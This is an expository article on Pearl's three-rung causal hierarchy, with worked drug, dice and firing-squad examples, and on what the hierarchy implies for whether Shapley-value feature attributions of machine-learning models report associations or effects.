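# Pearl's causal ladder and what explanations of machine-learning models can claim

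## The three rungs and how each is computed

The ladder of causation sorts questions about cause and effect into three rungs by what it takes to answer them. The first rung holds questions of association, such as how likely a disease is given a certain symptom. The second holds questions of intervention, such as whether a patient's headache will go away if they take an aspirin. The third holds counterfactual questions, which are about a case that is already over, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

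Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, arrived at the ladder in the 1990s while writing his textbook *Causality* (2000). The book's first chapter, *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, describes it as a hierarchy of predictions, interventions and counterfactuals, but doesn't call it a ladder. Pearl illustrates the hierarchy with three questions about a sprinkler beside a pavement. The prediction question is whether the pavement is slippery if we find the sprinkler off. The intervention question is whether the pavement would be slippery if we turned the sprinkler off. The counterfactual question is whether the pavement would have been slippery with the sprinkler off, given that the sprinkler is actually on and the pavement is not slippery.

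*The Book of Why* (2018), by Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, brought the image of a ladder to a wide public. Its opening chapter, *The Ladder of Causation*, ties the rungs to seeing, doing and imagining. Pearl and Mackenzie sort questions instead of defining causation because, in their view, debates over what causation is have been long and unproductive, whereas one can say exactly what a reasoner can work out with a causal model but not without one.

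Each rung has its own notation, which Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, reads out in words:

- Rung 1, association: P(y | x) is the probability that Y equals y, given the observation that X equals x.
- Rung 2, intervention: P(y | do(x)) is the probability that Y equals y, given that someone sets X to x from outside.
- Rung 3, counterfactual: P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′.

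Pearl illustrates the third rung with Joe, who has two years of college and a known salary, and asks how likely it is that Joe would be earning some other amount had he finished college.

Ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish the three rungs. "Patients on this drug do better" could describe what the records show, predict how the drug will affect the next patient, or claim that it helped the last one. The differences become clear when we have to calculate a number for each, which requires a model of how the records came about.

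### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Pearl uses the structural causal model, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines in four parts. The model has a set of variables of interest, such as treatment and survival, and a set of background (exogenous) variables, U, for factors it takes as given. Each variable of interest has a function that determines the variable's value from its direct causes and some of the background variables. The fourth part is a probability distribution over the background variables, P(u).

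One complete setting u of the background variables stands for one case, such as a patient, a customer or a throw of the dice. Once u is fixed, the functions determine every other variable, as long as no variable causes itself through some chain. All the randomness in the model comes from not knowing u. Pearl traces this picture to Laplace, who held that the laws of nature were deterministic and that chance was a product of human ignorance. He also has a technical reason for preferring it to a model whose mechanisms are themselves random. He argues that the probability that one event happened *because of* another has no definition in a purely random model. To talk about the same case under different conditions, something has to stay the same, and in a structural causal model u does.

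Bareinboim and colleagues start with a game in which someone rolls two fair dice and announces only their sum, X, and their difference, Y. The background variables are the two dice, so there are 36 equally likely cases. The dice match in six of them, so P(Y = 0) = 1/6. If the observed sum is 2, however, both dice must show a one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1.

Now suppose the announcer lies and reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. This is an intervention on X, written do(X = 2). The do-operator replaces the function that normally determines X with a constant and leaves every other function and the distribution P(u) unchanged. Here "X ← 2" replaces "X ← first die plus second die". The difference Y still depends on the dice as before, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is 1/6. When the announcer reports the true sum, P(Y = 0 | X = 2) is 1, because both dice must show 1.

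The idea of representing an action by changing an equation comes from econometrics and predates Pearl's work. In Pearl's textbook example, one equation describes how much of a product households buy at a given price, and another describes the price manufacturers charge at a given level of demand. If the government fixes the price, a constant replaces the second equation and the first stays the same. How demand responds to a fixed price therefore differs from how demand and price move together in an unregulated market, where both equations apply. The example assumes that price controls don't change how households respond to prices. If consumers start hoarding when they hear of the controls, the first equation no longer holds, and the modeller has to add hoarding to the model. Replacing one equation and keeping the rest defines an intervention, but an action in the world may not fit that definition.

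Yₓ(u) is the value that Y takes in case u after the replacement X ← x. It describes how a single case responds to an intervention, such as whether a particular patient, with a particular constitution, survives if given the drug. Y(u) is the value that Y takes without any intervention. With this notation, each rung is a rule for adding up the probabilities of cases.

- Rung 1: P(y) is the sum of P(u) over every case in which Y(u) = y. A conditional probability P(y | x) is the ratio of two such sums, one over the cases with both X(u) = x and Y(u) = y, the other over all cases with X(u) = x.
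- Rung 2: P(y | do(x)) is the sum of P(u) over every case in which Yₓ(u) = y.
- Rung 3: the joint probability of "Y would be y under x" and "X was x′ and Y was y′" is the sum of P(u) over every case that meets both descriptions, that is, with Yₓ(u) = y, X(u) = x′ and Y(u) = y′. Dividing by the probability of what actually happened gives P(yₓ | x′, y′).

All three rungs use the same cases and the same weights. On Rung 1 we run each case through the original functions, and on Rung 2 through the altered ones. On Rung 3 we run each case through both and keep its two results together, which is why a Rung 3 expression refers to two different worlds at once. Telling which rung a quantity belongs to is not always this quick. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) addresses this problem for arbitrary causal quantities and recasts the rungs in terms of potential outcomes,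 the statisticians' name for the responses Yₓ.

### A drug on all three rungs

The main worked example of Bareinboim and colleagues is a fictitious drug. There are three variables of interest, all of them yes-or-no: Z is hypertension, a symptom; X is taking the drug; Y is survival. Four background variables, also yes-or-no and independent of one another, make up a patient. Ur is natural resistance to the disease, which a quarter of patients have. Uz, Ux and Uy are unnamed outside influences on the symptom, the prescription and survival, and they equal 1 with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. The functions are these:

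- Z ← 1 if Ur = 1 and Uz = 1; otherwise 0.
- X ← 1 if Z = 1 and Ux = 1, or if Z = 0 and Ux = 0; otherwise 0.
- Y ← 1 if X = 1 and Ur = 1, or if X = 0 and Ur = Uy; otherwise 0.

Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and 95% of them do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. Resistant patients always survive on the drug and survive with probability 0.7 without it. Patients without resistance always die on the drug and survive with probability 0.3 without it. The drug therefore raises the survival chances of resistant patients by 30 percentage points and lowers those of other patients by 30. Nobody in the story can see whether a patient is resistant.

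The example has four yes-or-no background variables, so there are sixteen possible patients. The technical-report version of *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* lists them all with their probabilities. Because Uy doesn't affect who takes the drug, the sixteen can be sorted into four groups, and every figure in the example can be calculated from those groups.

| Group | Share of all patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
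|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant, took the drug | 0.215 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Resistant, did not take it | 0.035 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Not resistant, took the drug | 0.075 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not resistant, did not take it | 0.675 | 0 | 0.3 |

Rung 1 compares survival among patients who took the drug with survival among those who did not. Of all patients, 29% took the drug and 21.5% took it and survived, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.215/0.29, or 0.74. Among the 71% who did not take it, 70% of the resistant group and 30% of the other group survived. These survivors make up 22.7% of all patients, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.227/0.71, or 0.32. Patients on the drug were more than twice as likely to survive. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.42 (the chapter prints 0.43, which does not match its own figures).

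At Rung 2, if a health official orders the drug for everyone, the function for X becomes the constant 1. Only the resistant patients survive, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25. If the official bans the drug, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. The average effect of the drug on survival is therefore −0.15, and an official who mistook the Rung 1 gap for an effect would order a policy that causes deaths.

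The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Hypertension is a sign of resistance, and doctors prescribe the drug on the basis of hypertension, so 74% of those who took the drug were resistant, against 5% of those who did not. Most people on the drug therefore had good prospects anyway. Those prospects count towards the drug's apparent success on Rung 1, but not under do(X = 1), because the replacement cuts the link from hypertension to prescription.

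Although the drug lowers survival on average, overall survival under the doctors' practice is 0.215 + 0.227, or about 0.44, which is higher than if they had treated everyone or no one. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors chose their patients well, and the table supports this. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, whereas about 60% would have survived without it. This comparison belongs to Rung 3 because it concerns what would have happened to people who took the drug if they had not taken it.

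### Working back from a known outcome

Consider, then, the patients who did not take the drug and died. Would it have saved them? The Rung 2 figure for treating everyone, 0.25, is the wrong number, since it averages over patients who had nothing in common with these. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, has a recipe in three steps for questions of this sort:

1. Abduction. Use what happened to update the probabilities of the background variables, from P(u) to P(u | e), where e is the evidence about the case.
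2. Action. Replace the function for X with the constant x.
3. Prediction. Compute Y in the altered model, with the updated probabilities.

Pearl describes the steps in terms of time. The first uses what is now known to explain the past, the second changes the past just enough to make the supposition true, and the third works out what would have happened from there.

For the drug, the evidence is X = 0 and Y = 0, meaning that the patient was untreated and died. Such patients make up 48.3% of the population: 1.05% were resistant but unlucky, and 47.25% had no resistance. Abduction therefore lowers the probability of resistance from 0.25 to 0.0105/0.483, or 0.0217. The action sets X to 1. Only resistant patients survive in the altered model, so the prediction is that about 2% of these patients would have lived had they taken the drug.

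The same steps for untreated patients who *survived* give a 0.1079 probability of surviving on the drug, so about 89% of them would have died on it. An official choosing a policy beforehand could not have told these patients apart from the untreated patients who died. Their outcomes give information about what kind of patient each one was, and rung 3 uses that information.

Courts need numbers like these. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note by Pearl, cites the "but for" test in civil law, under which a defendant caused an injury if, more likely than not, it would not have occurred without the defendant's action. A patient who took the drug and died must have had no resistance, and would have survived without the drug with probability 0.3. That is less than one half, so under this test the drug did not cause the death, even though it kills everyone without resistance. The test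 is a Rung 3 rule, so neither the 0.74 nor the minus 0.15 would help a judge apply it, though some may think it a poor rule for pharmaceutical liability.

The recipe for computing a counterfactual differs from ordinary conditioning with an extra assumption, as two sentences that Pearl takes from the philosophical literature show. Most people accept that if Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did, but few accept that if Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have. To judge the first sentence, we keep Kennedy's death as a fact and look for another explanation. For the second, we go back, remove Oswald's shot, and work out what would have followed, leaving open whether Kennedy dies. Abduction uses the death as evidence about the background but does not carry it over into the altered world.

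Pearl and Mackenzie's firing squad example shows the steps without any probabilities. A court order leads a captain to signal, two soldiers fire if and only if he signals, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Suppose the prisoner is dead, and we want to know whether he would be alive if the first soldier had not fired. We infer from the death that the court gave the order (abduction). We then set the first soldier to "does not fire" and disconnect him from the captain (action). The captain still signals, the second soldier still fires, and the prisoner still dies (prediction). On Rung 1, if we instead *learn* that the first soldier did not fire, without knowing the outcome, we infer that there was no signal, so there was no order and the prisoner is alive.

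Philosophers had an account of counterfactuals long before Pearl. In David Lewis's version, the best known, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the worlds most similar to the actual one among those where its supposition is true. It is hard to say what counts as similar. Kit Fine objected that people accept the sentence "had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started", even though a world in which someone had disconnected the switch and no war followed resembles the actual world much more closely than a world in ruins. Pearl uses the model's functions to define the smallest change. One replaces only the function for pressing the button, which leaves the switch as it was. He keeps the idea of minimal change but bases it on mechanisms instead of appearances. Anyone who uses this method therefore has to specify the mechanisms, and two people with different models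 may get different answers from the same facts.

Not everyone accepts that all the rungs are meaningful. Bareinboim and colleagues mention doubts by the philosopher Tim Maudlin about the second and by the statistician Philip Dawid about the third. They reply that if a structural causal model describes a domain, then every quantity on every rung has a definite value there, whether or not anyone can determine it.

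### Explanations of models as claims on a rung

The drug example gave the functions and the background probabilities. Researchers seldom have all of this information. They have observations, or at best experiments, and data from a lower rung do not in general settle a question on a higher one. The ladder is therefore useful for testing explanations, including explanations of machine-learning models. An explanation of a model's behaviour makes a claim on some rung, and it needs evidence that can support a claim on that rung.

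Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply this test to research on the inner workings of language models. They ask researchers to first name the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. Their running example is refusal, when a model declines to carry out a harmful request. If certain activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, predict whether the model refuses, a researcher can make the Rung 1 claim that refusal can be read from them. If the researcher overwrites the activations and measures how much more often the model then refuses over a set of prompts, the result supports a Rung 2 claim about that change under the conditions of the test. A Rung 3 claim is about what change to the activations would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that had already tricked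 it into complying. A bank also makes a Rung 3 claim when it tells a rejected applicant, "had your income been higher, the loan would have been granted."

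## Why data from one rung cannot answer questions on the next

Different functions can produce the same data, so researchers who have only the data cannot always tell which functions are at work. Suppose that two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, match in every record, and that both are 1 in half of the records. Two structural causal models could lie behind this, each with a fair coin Z as its only source of chance:

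- Common-cause model: X ← Z and Y ← Z.
- Copying model: X ← Z and Y ← X.

Every Rung 1 quantity is the same in both models, but they differ when someone sets X to 1 from outside. In the common-cause model, Y still follows the coin, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/2. In the copying model, Y follows X, so the probability is 1. A million more records would not help distinguish the models, because both predict the same records. A short experiment might, since seeing Y = 0 even once in ten trials with X set to 1 would rule out the copying model.

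The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives an example in Boston Review. Suppose red cars have more accidents than other cars. If this is because other drivers misjudge the speed of red objects, a buyer would be safer in another colour. If it is because thrill-seekers like red and also drive badly, the colour makes no difference.

Experiments leave a similar gap between Rung 2 and Rung 3. This time let X and U be two independent fair coins, where U is a background variable that nobody can see:

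- No-effect model: Y ← U.
- Xor model: Y ← X xor U, which is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1, and otherwise 0.

| Value of U | Share of cases | No-effect model: Y if X is 0 | No-effect model: Y if X is 1 | Xor model: Y if X is 0 | Xor model: Y if X is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y appears in a quarter of the records. If an experimenter sets X to either value, Y is 1 half of the time in both models. If the experimenter sets Y instead, X is still 1 half of the time in both. The two models therefore agree on everything on Rungs 1 and 2.

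For a single case with X = 1 and Y = 1, the two models imply opposite values for what Y would have been had X been 0. Under the no-effect model, U must have been 1, so Y would still have been 1. Under the xor model, U must have been 0, so Y would have been 0.

Bareinboim and colleagues interpret a close variant of this pair medically, with X as a treatment and Y as recovery. In a trial, half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated patients. This could be because the treatment does nothing, or because it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second.

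### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that pairs like these are the normal situation. Their result uses two definitions. Two models *agree* on a rung if every quantity on that rung has the same value in both. A higher rung *collapses* to a lower one for a model M if every model that has the same variables of interest as M and agrees with M on the lower rung also agrees with M on the higher rung. Enough data from the lower rung would then answer every question on the higher one.

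By the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the set of models in which any rung collapses to a lower one has measure zero. The theorem covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, in which no variable causes itself. It follows that answering the questions on a rung in general requires knowledge from that rung or a higher one. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had already expressed the same idea as "no causes in, no causes out".

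"Measure zero" means having no volume. The proof groups together models that agree on all of Rung 3 and describes each group by a finite list of probabilities, so each group is a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points where a collapse occurs have no volume in that space, just as a line has no area in a square. Models with a collapse exist, but the chance of drawing one at random from any smooth distribution is zero.

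The result is stronger between Rung 1 and Rung 2. Rung 2 never collapses to Rung 1, meaning that for any model there is another with the same observations but different effects. In the drug example, one way to build such a model is to write the doctors' decision in terms of the patient's background variables and put that expression into the survival function in place of X. Every patient then has the same treatment and outcome as before, so the records do not change, but survival no longer depends on the drug. About 44% of patients survive whatever a health official orders, whereas in the original model both an order to treat everyone and a ban lower that figure.

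The step from Rung 2 to Rung 3 takes more care, because most changes to a function also change the results of some experiment. In *Comment*, his 2000 reply to the statistician Philip Dawid, Pearl lists the only four ways a yes-or-no outcome can respond to a yes-or-no treatment. For a drug, the four kinds of patient are those who survive either way, those who die either way, those the drug saves (they survive only with it) and those it harms (they survive only without it). A perfect trial measures two survival rates. The rate with the drug is the share of patients who survive either way plus the share it saves, and the rate without the drug is the share who survive either way plus the share it harms.

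The two trial results cannot in general determine the four shares, even though the shares add up to one. If 1% of the population moves from "survive either way" to "saved" and another 1% moves from "die either way" to "harmed", both trial results stay the same, but the drug now saves more people and harms more people. Going from the no-effect model to the xor model moves everyone in this way. The general proof uses the same method, swapping two background settings with a small probability.

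The shift is impossible in both directions only if at least one of the two "either way" groups is empty and at least one of the "saved" and "harmed" groups is empty. If chance alone decides who takes the drug, we can picture the possible mixtures of patients as a solid tetrahedron with one kind of patient at each corner. The exceptional mixtures lie on its edges, so they take up none of its volume. The copying model is at a corner. An experimenter who found that Y always followed X would know how every case responds, so in that model Rung 3 does collapse to Rung 2.

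Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that the same happens in any model without randomness. Their main result, however, is a proof that no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to justify drawing counterfactual conclusions from experiments, even if the researcher has unlimited data from every conceivable experiment and knows the order of the variables in time. A researcher who makes such an assumption must therefore have other grounds for it, such as knowledge of how the drug works.

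### Graphs, bounds and known mechanisms

The theorem is about data used without assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that causal inference is impossible. The absence of a collapse means that at least one question on the higher rung cannot be answered from the lower rung's data alone, though others may be answerable.

The most common extra assumption is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first enters the second's function. A graph leaves out what the functions are, and its content lies mainly in the missing arrows. In the drug example, suppose a researcher knows only that doctors prescribe on the basis of hypertension and that nothing else affects both the prescription and survival. Among patients with the same blood pressure, it is then a matter of chance who gets the drug, and a comparison between them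 is fair. The researcher can make the comparison within each group and average the results by the size of the groups. This is the "back-door" formula, in which the sum runs over the values of Z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

In the records, 23.75% of patients have hypertension. Of these, all who took the drug survived, as did 70% of those who did not. Among patients without hypertension, 1.6% survived with the drug and 30.7% without it. Averaging these rates, weighted by the share of patients with and without hypertension, gives survival rates of 0.25 with the drug and 0.40 without, which are the true Rung 2 values. The researcher has reached them from observations alone, without seeing who is resistant. The altered model, in which the drug has no effect, fits the same records but contradicts the graph, because in that model the unnamed influence on the doctors' decisions also affects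 survival directly.

Only some graphs permit such a calculation. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator, determines which ones do. If the rules cannot express an effect in terms of quantities the researcher has data for, the graph and the data do not identify that effect.

Even when a quantity is not identifiable, the data may limit it to a range. For example, a trial of the fictitious drug would find that 25% of patients survive on it. The drug can't save more patients than that, so the share it saves is between 0 and 25%. Statisticians call this share the probability of necessity and sufficiency, because for these patients the drug is both necessary and sufficient for survival.

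Records of ordinary practice narrow this range from both sides. Under the doctors' practice 44.2% of patients survived, whereas 40% would have survived if nobody had taken the drug. The drug therefore saves at least 4.2% of patients. Any patient whom the drug harms either took it and died or did not take it and lived. These two groups make up 30.2% of patients, so the drug harms at most that share. The trial shows that the share it harms is 15 percentage points larger than the share it saves, so it saves at most 15.2%.

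If the trial also reports results by blood pressure, the range narrows again. Everyone with hypertension survives on the drug, and 30% of them would die without it, which comes to 7.1% of all patients. Few of the other patients survive on the drug, so they can add at most 1.25 percentage points. The drug therefore saves between 7.1% and 8.4% of patients, and the full model gives 7.5%.

A post on Pearl's blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, gives a starker example. Half of the subjects choose a treatment, and the outcome is good for 90% of those who do and 10% of those who don't. If a trial then finds an average effect of zero, at most 10% of people benefit from the treatment. If it finds an effect of 0.5, between 50% and 60% do. Bounds can also be too wide to be of much use. With both trial data and records from the no-effect and xor models, the share who benefit could still be anywhere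 from 0, as in the no-effect model, to 1/2, as in the xor model.

A lower bound above zero can matter even when the average effect is zero. Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, imagines a teaching programme that looks useless on average but whose bounds show that it helped between 12% and 23% of students. A school might then try to find those students before scrapping the programme. Stronger assumptions can narrow a range to a single value. If the drug harms nobody, for example, the share it saves is the difference between the two survival rates. Pearl observes that data can refute this assumption, as they would for the fictitious drug, which lowers survival. But by Ibeling and Icard's result, data cannot establish it.

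So far the researcher has not known the functions. Someone who knows both the functions and the probabilities of the background variables can compute the answers to questions on every rung. Bareinboim and colleagues mention Newtonian physics and molecular biology as fields where scientists may know this much. A trained neural network is a clearer example, because its functions are arithmetic on stored numbers. Anyone with a copy can run it twice on the same input, once unchanged and once with an activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment at the same moment. The theorem therefore puts no comparable limit on what a researcher can learn about the network's own computation. It still limits what anyone can learn from data about the world outside the network, such as what else would be different about a loan applicant who earned more.

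### Objections from Dawid and Maudlin

Some critics think the third rung requires too much. Nobody can observe how one patient responds both with and without a drug, so Dawid argued in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000) that assumptions about how the two responses are related cannot be tested empirically, even though a researcher's conclusions may depend on them. He also proposed that two models should lead to the same inferences if no observation can tell them apart, a principle he called Jeffreys's law. The no-effect and xor models violate this principle, since no trial can tell them apart but they disagree completely about the patient who died.

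Dawid accepted some causal questions. He contrasted "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" with "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" In his view, the first needs no counterfactuals, only a forecast of what will follow from each choice. The second involves counterfactuals, and he thought it would seldom have an unambiguous answer without an essentially deterministic theory of how aspirin works. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2021) develops the forecasting approach further and presents causal inference as "assisted decision-making", in which people use outside data to help with their own choices.

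Pearl replied that science is full of claims about what nobody observed. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at another current. Physicists routinely test the law, even though no one can run both currents through the resistor at once. Pearl thought claims about aspirin could be tested too. If a headache went away because of the aspirin, the same person should be more likely than average to benefit next time, and researchers can check this by following people through many headaches.

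That reply depends on what stays the same from one headache to the next, as Pearl partly concedes when he assumes that a person's characteristics do not change. Suppose U in the no-effect and xor models is a lasting trait. A doctor who treats one patient on some days and not on others will then see Y stay constant under the no-effect model and switch with the treatment under the xor model. But if a new U is drawn at random every day, each day is like a new patient, and no series of trials can separate the models. Trials also cannot be repeated on a patient who has died, so Pearl's answer works better for headaches than for the court cases in which people most want to know what caused a death.

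The two agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Pearl accepts a version of Jeffreys's law as a limit on conclusions, under which nobody should assert a counterfactual that the data and the stated assumptions leave open. But he refuses to ban unobservable terms from the model, and compares such a ban to banning division so that nobody divides by zero. Both would therefore decline to answer the question about the dead patient from the trial alone.

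Experiments can also measure some quantities on Rung 3. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine patients who choose between a human doctor and an AI physician. In a trial that ignores their preferences, 94% survive with the human and 89% with the AI. Yet patients inclined to choose the human survive more often with the AI (85% versus 80%), and patients inclined to choose the AI survive more often with the human (98% versus 90%). These figures are on Rung 3 because they combine what a patient would have chosen with what happens under the other choice. An experimenter could still measure them by asking each patient's preference before assigning the treatment at random.

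Maudlin, whom Bareinboim and colleagues list as a sceptic about Rung 2, accepts Pearl's treatment of interventions in his 2019 review of *The Book of Why*. He objects instead to the line between Rung 2 and Rung 3, calling the separation "a mistake". Suppose you are holding a Tiffany lamp over a stone floor while a fly buzzes around your head. You could let go and swat the fly, but you hold on because you foresee that the lamp would shatter. You are then committed to the claim that the lamp would have shattered had you let go. Maudlin concludes that nobody can think causally without also thinking counterfactually, and that Pearl's ladder has too many rungs.

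In *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), Pearl grants that one can phrase an intervention as a counterfactual but denies that one has to. For averages over a population, it's enough to erase the arrows into the variable being set, and a randomised trial can check the result. But the do-operator cannot express some counterfactual questions, such as whether a drug caused Joe's death or whether an employer discriminated by sex in hiring.

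The lamp is one of the exceptional cases. Lamps do not shatter while someone holds them safely, so two of the four possible response patterns never occur. Seeing a lamp intact in someone's hand therefore gives no information about whether it would have broken if dropped, and the counterfactual probability is just the rate at which dropped lamps break. Maudlin's inference is sound there, but it doesn't carry over to the patient who took a treatment and died. In that case, someone could know the result of every possible trial and still not know whether the treatment was to blame. Maudlin also claims that a creature able to foresee the results of its actions must be able to entertain counterfactuals. That is a claim about minds, while the theorem is about what can be inferred from which data, so both could be true.

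## Whether feature attributions report associations or effects

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants and tells one of them that low savings took 40 points off their score. This is a feature attribution, a number for each input feature that measures how much it contributed to the model's output. The applicant could take it as a statement about the model, describing how the output depends on the numbers entered, or as a statement about the world, describing how their circumstances affect one another and, through the model, the score. The two can differ. For example, people who earn more tend to save more, so a pay rise might improve the score even if the model doesn't use income.

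Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, formalize this distinction. They separate an object's true features, such as a person's actual income, from the inputs the algorithm receives. Each input is usually a copy of the true feature, but a clerk can always type in a different number. The inputs cause the output because the software calculates the output from them. The output here is the score, not whether the applicant will repay. The true features may be related to one another in any way.

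In a structural causal model, each input has a function that copies the true feature, and the machine-learning model f computes the output from the inputs. Typing in a higher income replaces the income input's copying function with a constant and leaves the applicant's savings unchanged. A real pay rise changes the applicant's true income, which may change their true savings, so it can affect the output through both inputs.

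### Shapley values and the dropped feature

Most of the argument about what attributions mean concerns Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized them for explaining models in 2017 with a method called SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output.

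To calculate the values, we reveal the features one at a time and note how much the expected output changes as we add each one. The change depends on what we have already revealed, so we average over every possible order. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The value function v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in S.

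Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties. The values add up to the total, players who contribute equally to every set get equal values, a player who adds nothing to any set gets zero, and the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each. But the proof takes v as given, and for a model somebody has to choose it. A model needs a number in every field, so one can't simply leave a feature out. The usual solution is to average over the values that the missing feature might have had, and there are two common ways to do this:

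- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. We average the output over people who share the known values.
- Unconditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. We take everyone's record, overwrite the known features with this applicant's values, and average the output.

Many authors call the unconditional version "marginal" or "interventional". The two versions agree if the features are independent of one another.

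Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are binary, and they are always equal, with both being 1 in half of the records. For example, x₁ could indicate high savings and x₂ high income, in which case the model's score depends on savings alone. For an applicant who has both, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the attributions for the two features must add up to 1/2.

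| Known features | Conditional average output | Unconditional average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Savings | 1 | 1 |
| Income | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where income is the only known feature. Everyone with a high income also has high savings, so the average output among high earners is 1. If we instead set income to high in every record, no output changes, and the average stays at 1/2.

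In the conditional version, revealing income before savings raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and revealing it after savings adds nothing. Income therefore gets 1/4, the average of 1/2 and 0, and savings gets the other 1/4. In the unconditional version, income adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and savings gets the whole 1/2.

The conditional version gives half of the credit to a number that the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the unconditional version is the right one. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP values with the conditional average, found it hard to compute, and approximated it by the unconditional one on the assumption that features are independent. Other researchers then worked on better estimates of the conditional average. In the view of Janzing and colleagues, the approximation was already the correct quantity, so the later estimates moved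 away from it.

They also ran an experiment on smartphone sensor data. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and computed both kinds of Shapley value for a random record. The unconditional values came closer to the benchmark, which was each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. For a linear model, however, the unconditional value exactly equals that benchmark. The experiment therefore measures how much the two versions differ on real data, but it is not evidence for preferring either one.

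### Why the unconditional average is an intervention

The better argument for the unconditional version uses the do-operator. Suppose we set some of the inputs from outside. Each of these inputs stops copying its true feature and becomes a constant. The other inputs go on copying theirs, and people's circumstances do not respond to what someone types into a form, so the other inputs keep the joint distribution they have in the whole population. The average output is then

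E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

which is the unconditional value function. The back-door formula leads to the same place, with the remaining inputs in the role that blood pressure had in the drug example. Weighting them by their distribution among people with the known values, instead of among everyone, would give the conditional average.

For the model that scores only savings, the average score among people with high income is 1, but the average score under do(income = 1) is 1/2. This matches the common-cause model of the last section, where X predicted Y perfectly but setting X had no effect on Y. The conditional value function is therefore a Rung 1 quantity. The unconditional one is on Rung 2, as long as the system in question is the model. The explanation is about one applicant, but it does not reach Rung 3, because it substitutes the applicant's values into other people's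 records instead of using them as evidence about what else was true of that applicant.

A Rung 2 quantity of this kind is still not the effect of any particular change. Savings gets 1/2 in the unconditional version, but switching the savings input from 1 to 0 would lower the output by 1. The two numbers differ because the Shapley value compares the applicant with an average and then averages over orders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that published applied papers have wrongly claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution.

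### Indirect influence and impossible inputs

For some purposes, a score of zero is wrong for a feature that the model doesn't use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a debate over such "indirect influence" and mentions redlining, where a lender's decisions follow neighbourhood boundaries that stand in for race. If the lender's model uses neighbourhood but not race, the unconditional Shapley value for race is exactly zero, however closely the two match. The conditional value can be nonzero, because knowing someone's race helps to predict where they live. Some researchers see this as a strength, since it can expose a proxy. Others find it paradoxical to credit a feature for an output it cannot change.

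An auditor looking for proxies has good reason to want the conditional version, but can't use it to identify which feature is the proxy. In the savings example, income and savings each get 1/4, and those figures don't show which of them the model uses.

The conditional values also depend on which features the auditor lists. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a feature with an exact copy. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1, where A and B are independent fair coins. If both are 1, the output is 3/4 above average and each feature gets 3/8. Now add a third feature, C, that always equals B. The value of A rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each. The predictions haven't changed, yet A now looks more important than B and C combined. If B were a protected characteristic and C a seemingly neutral feature that matched it, a fairness audit that listed C would give B a lower value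 than one that didn't, even though the model is effectively the same.

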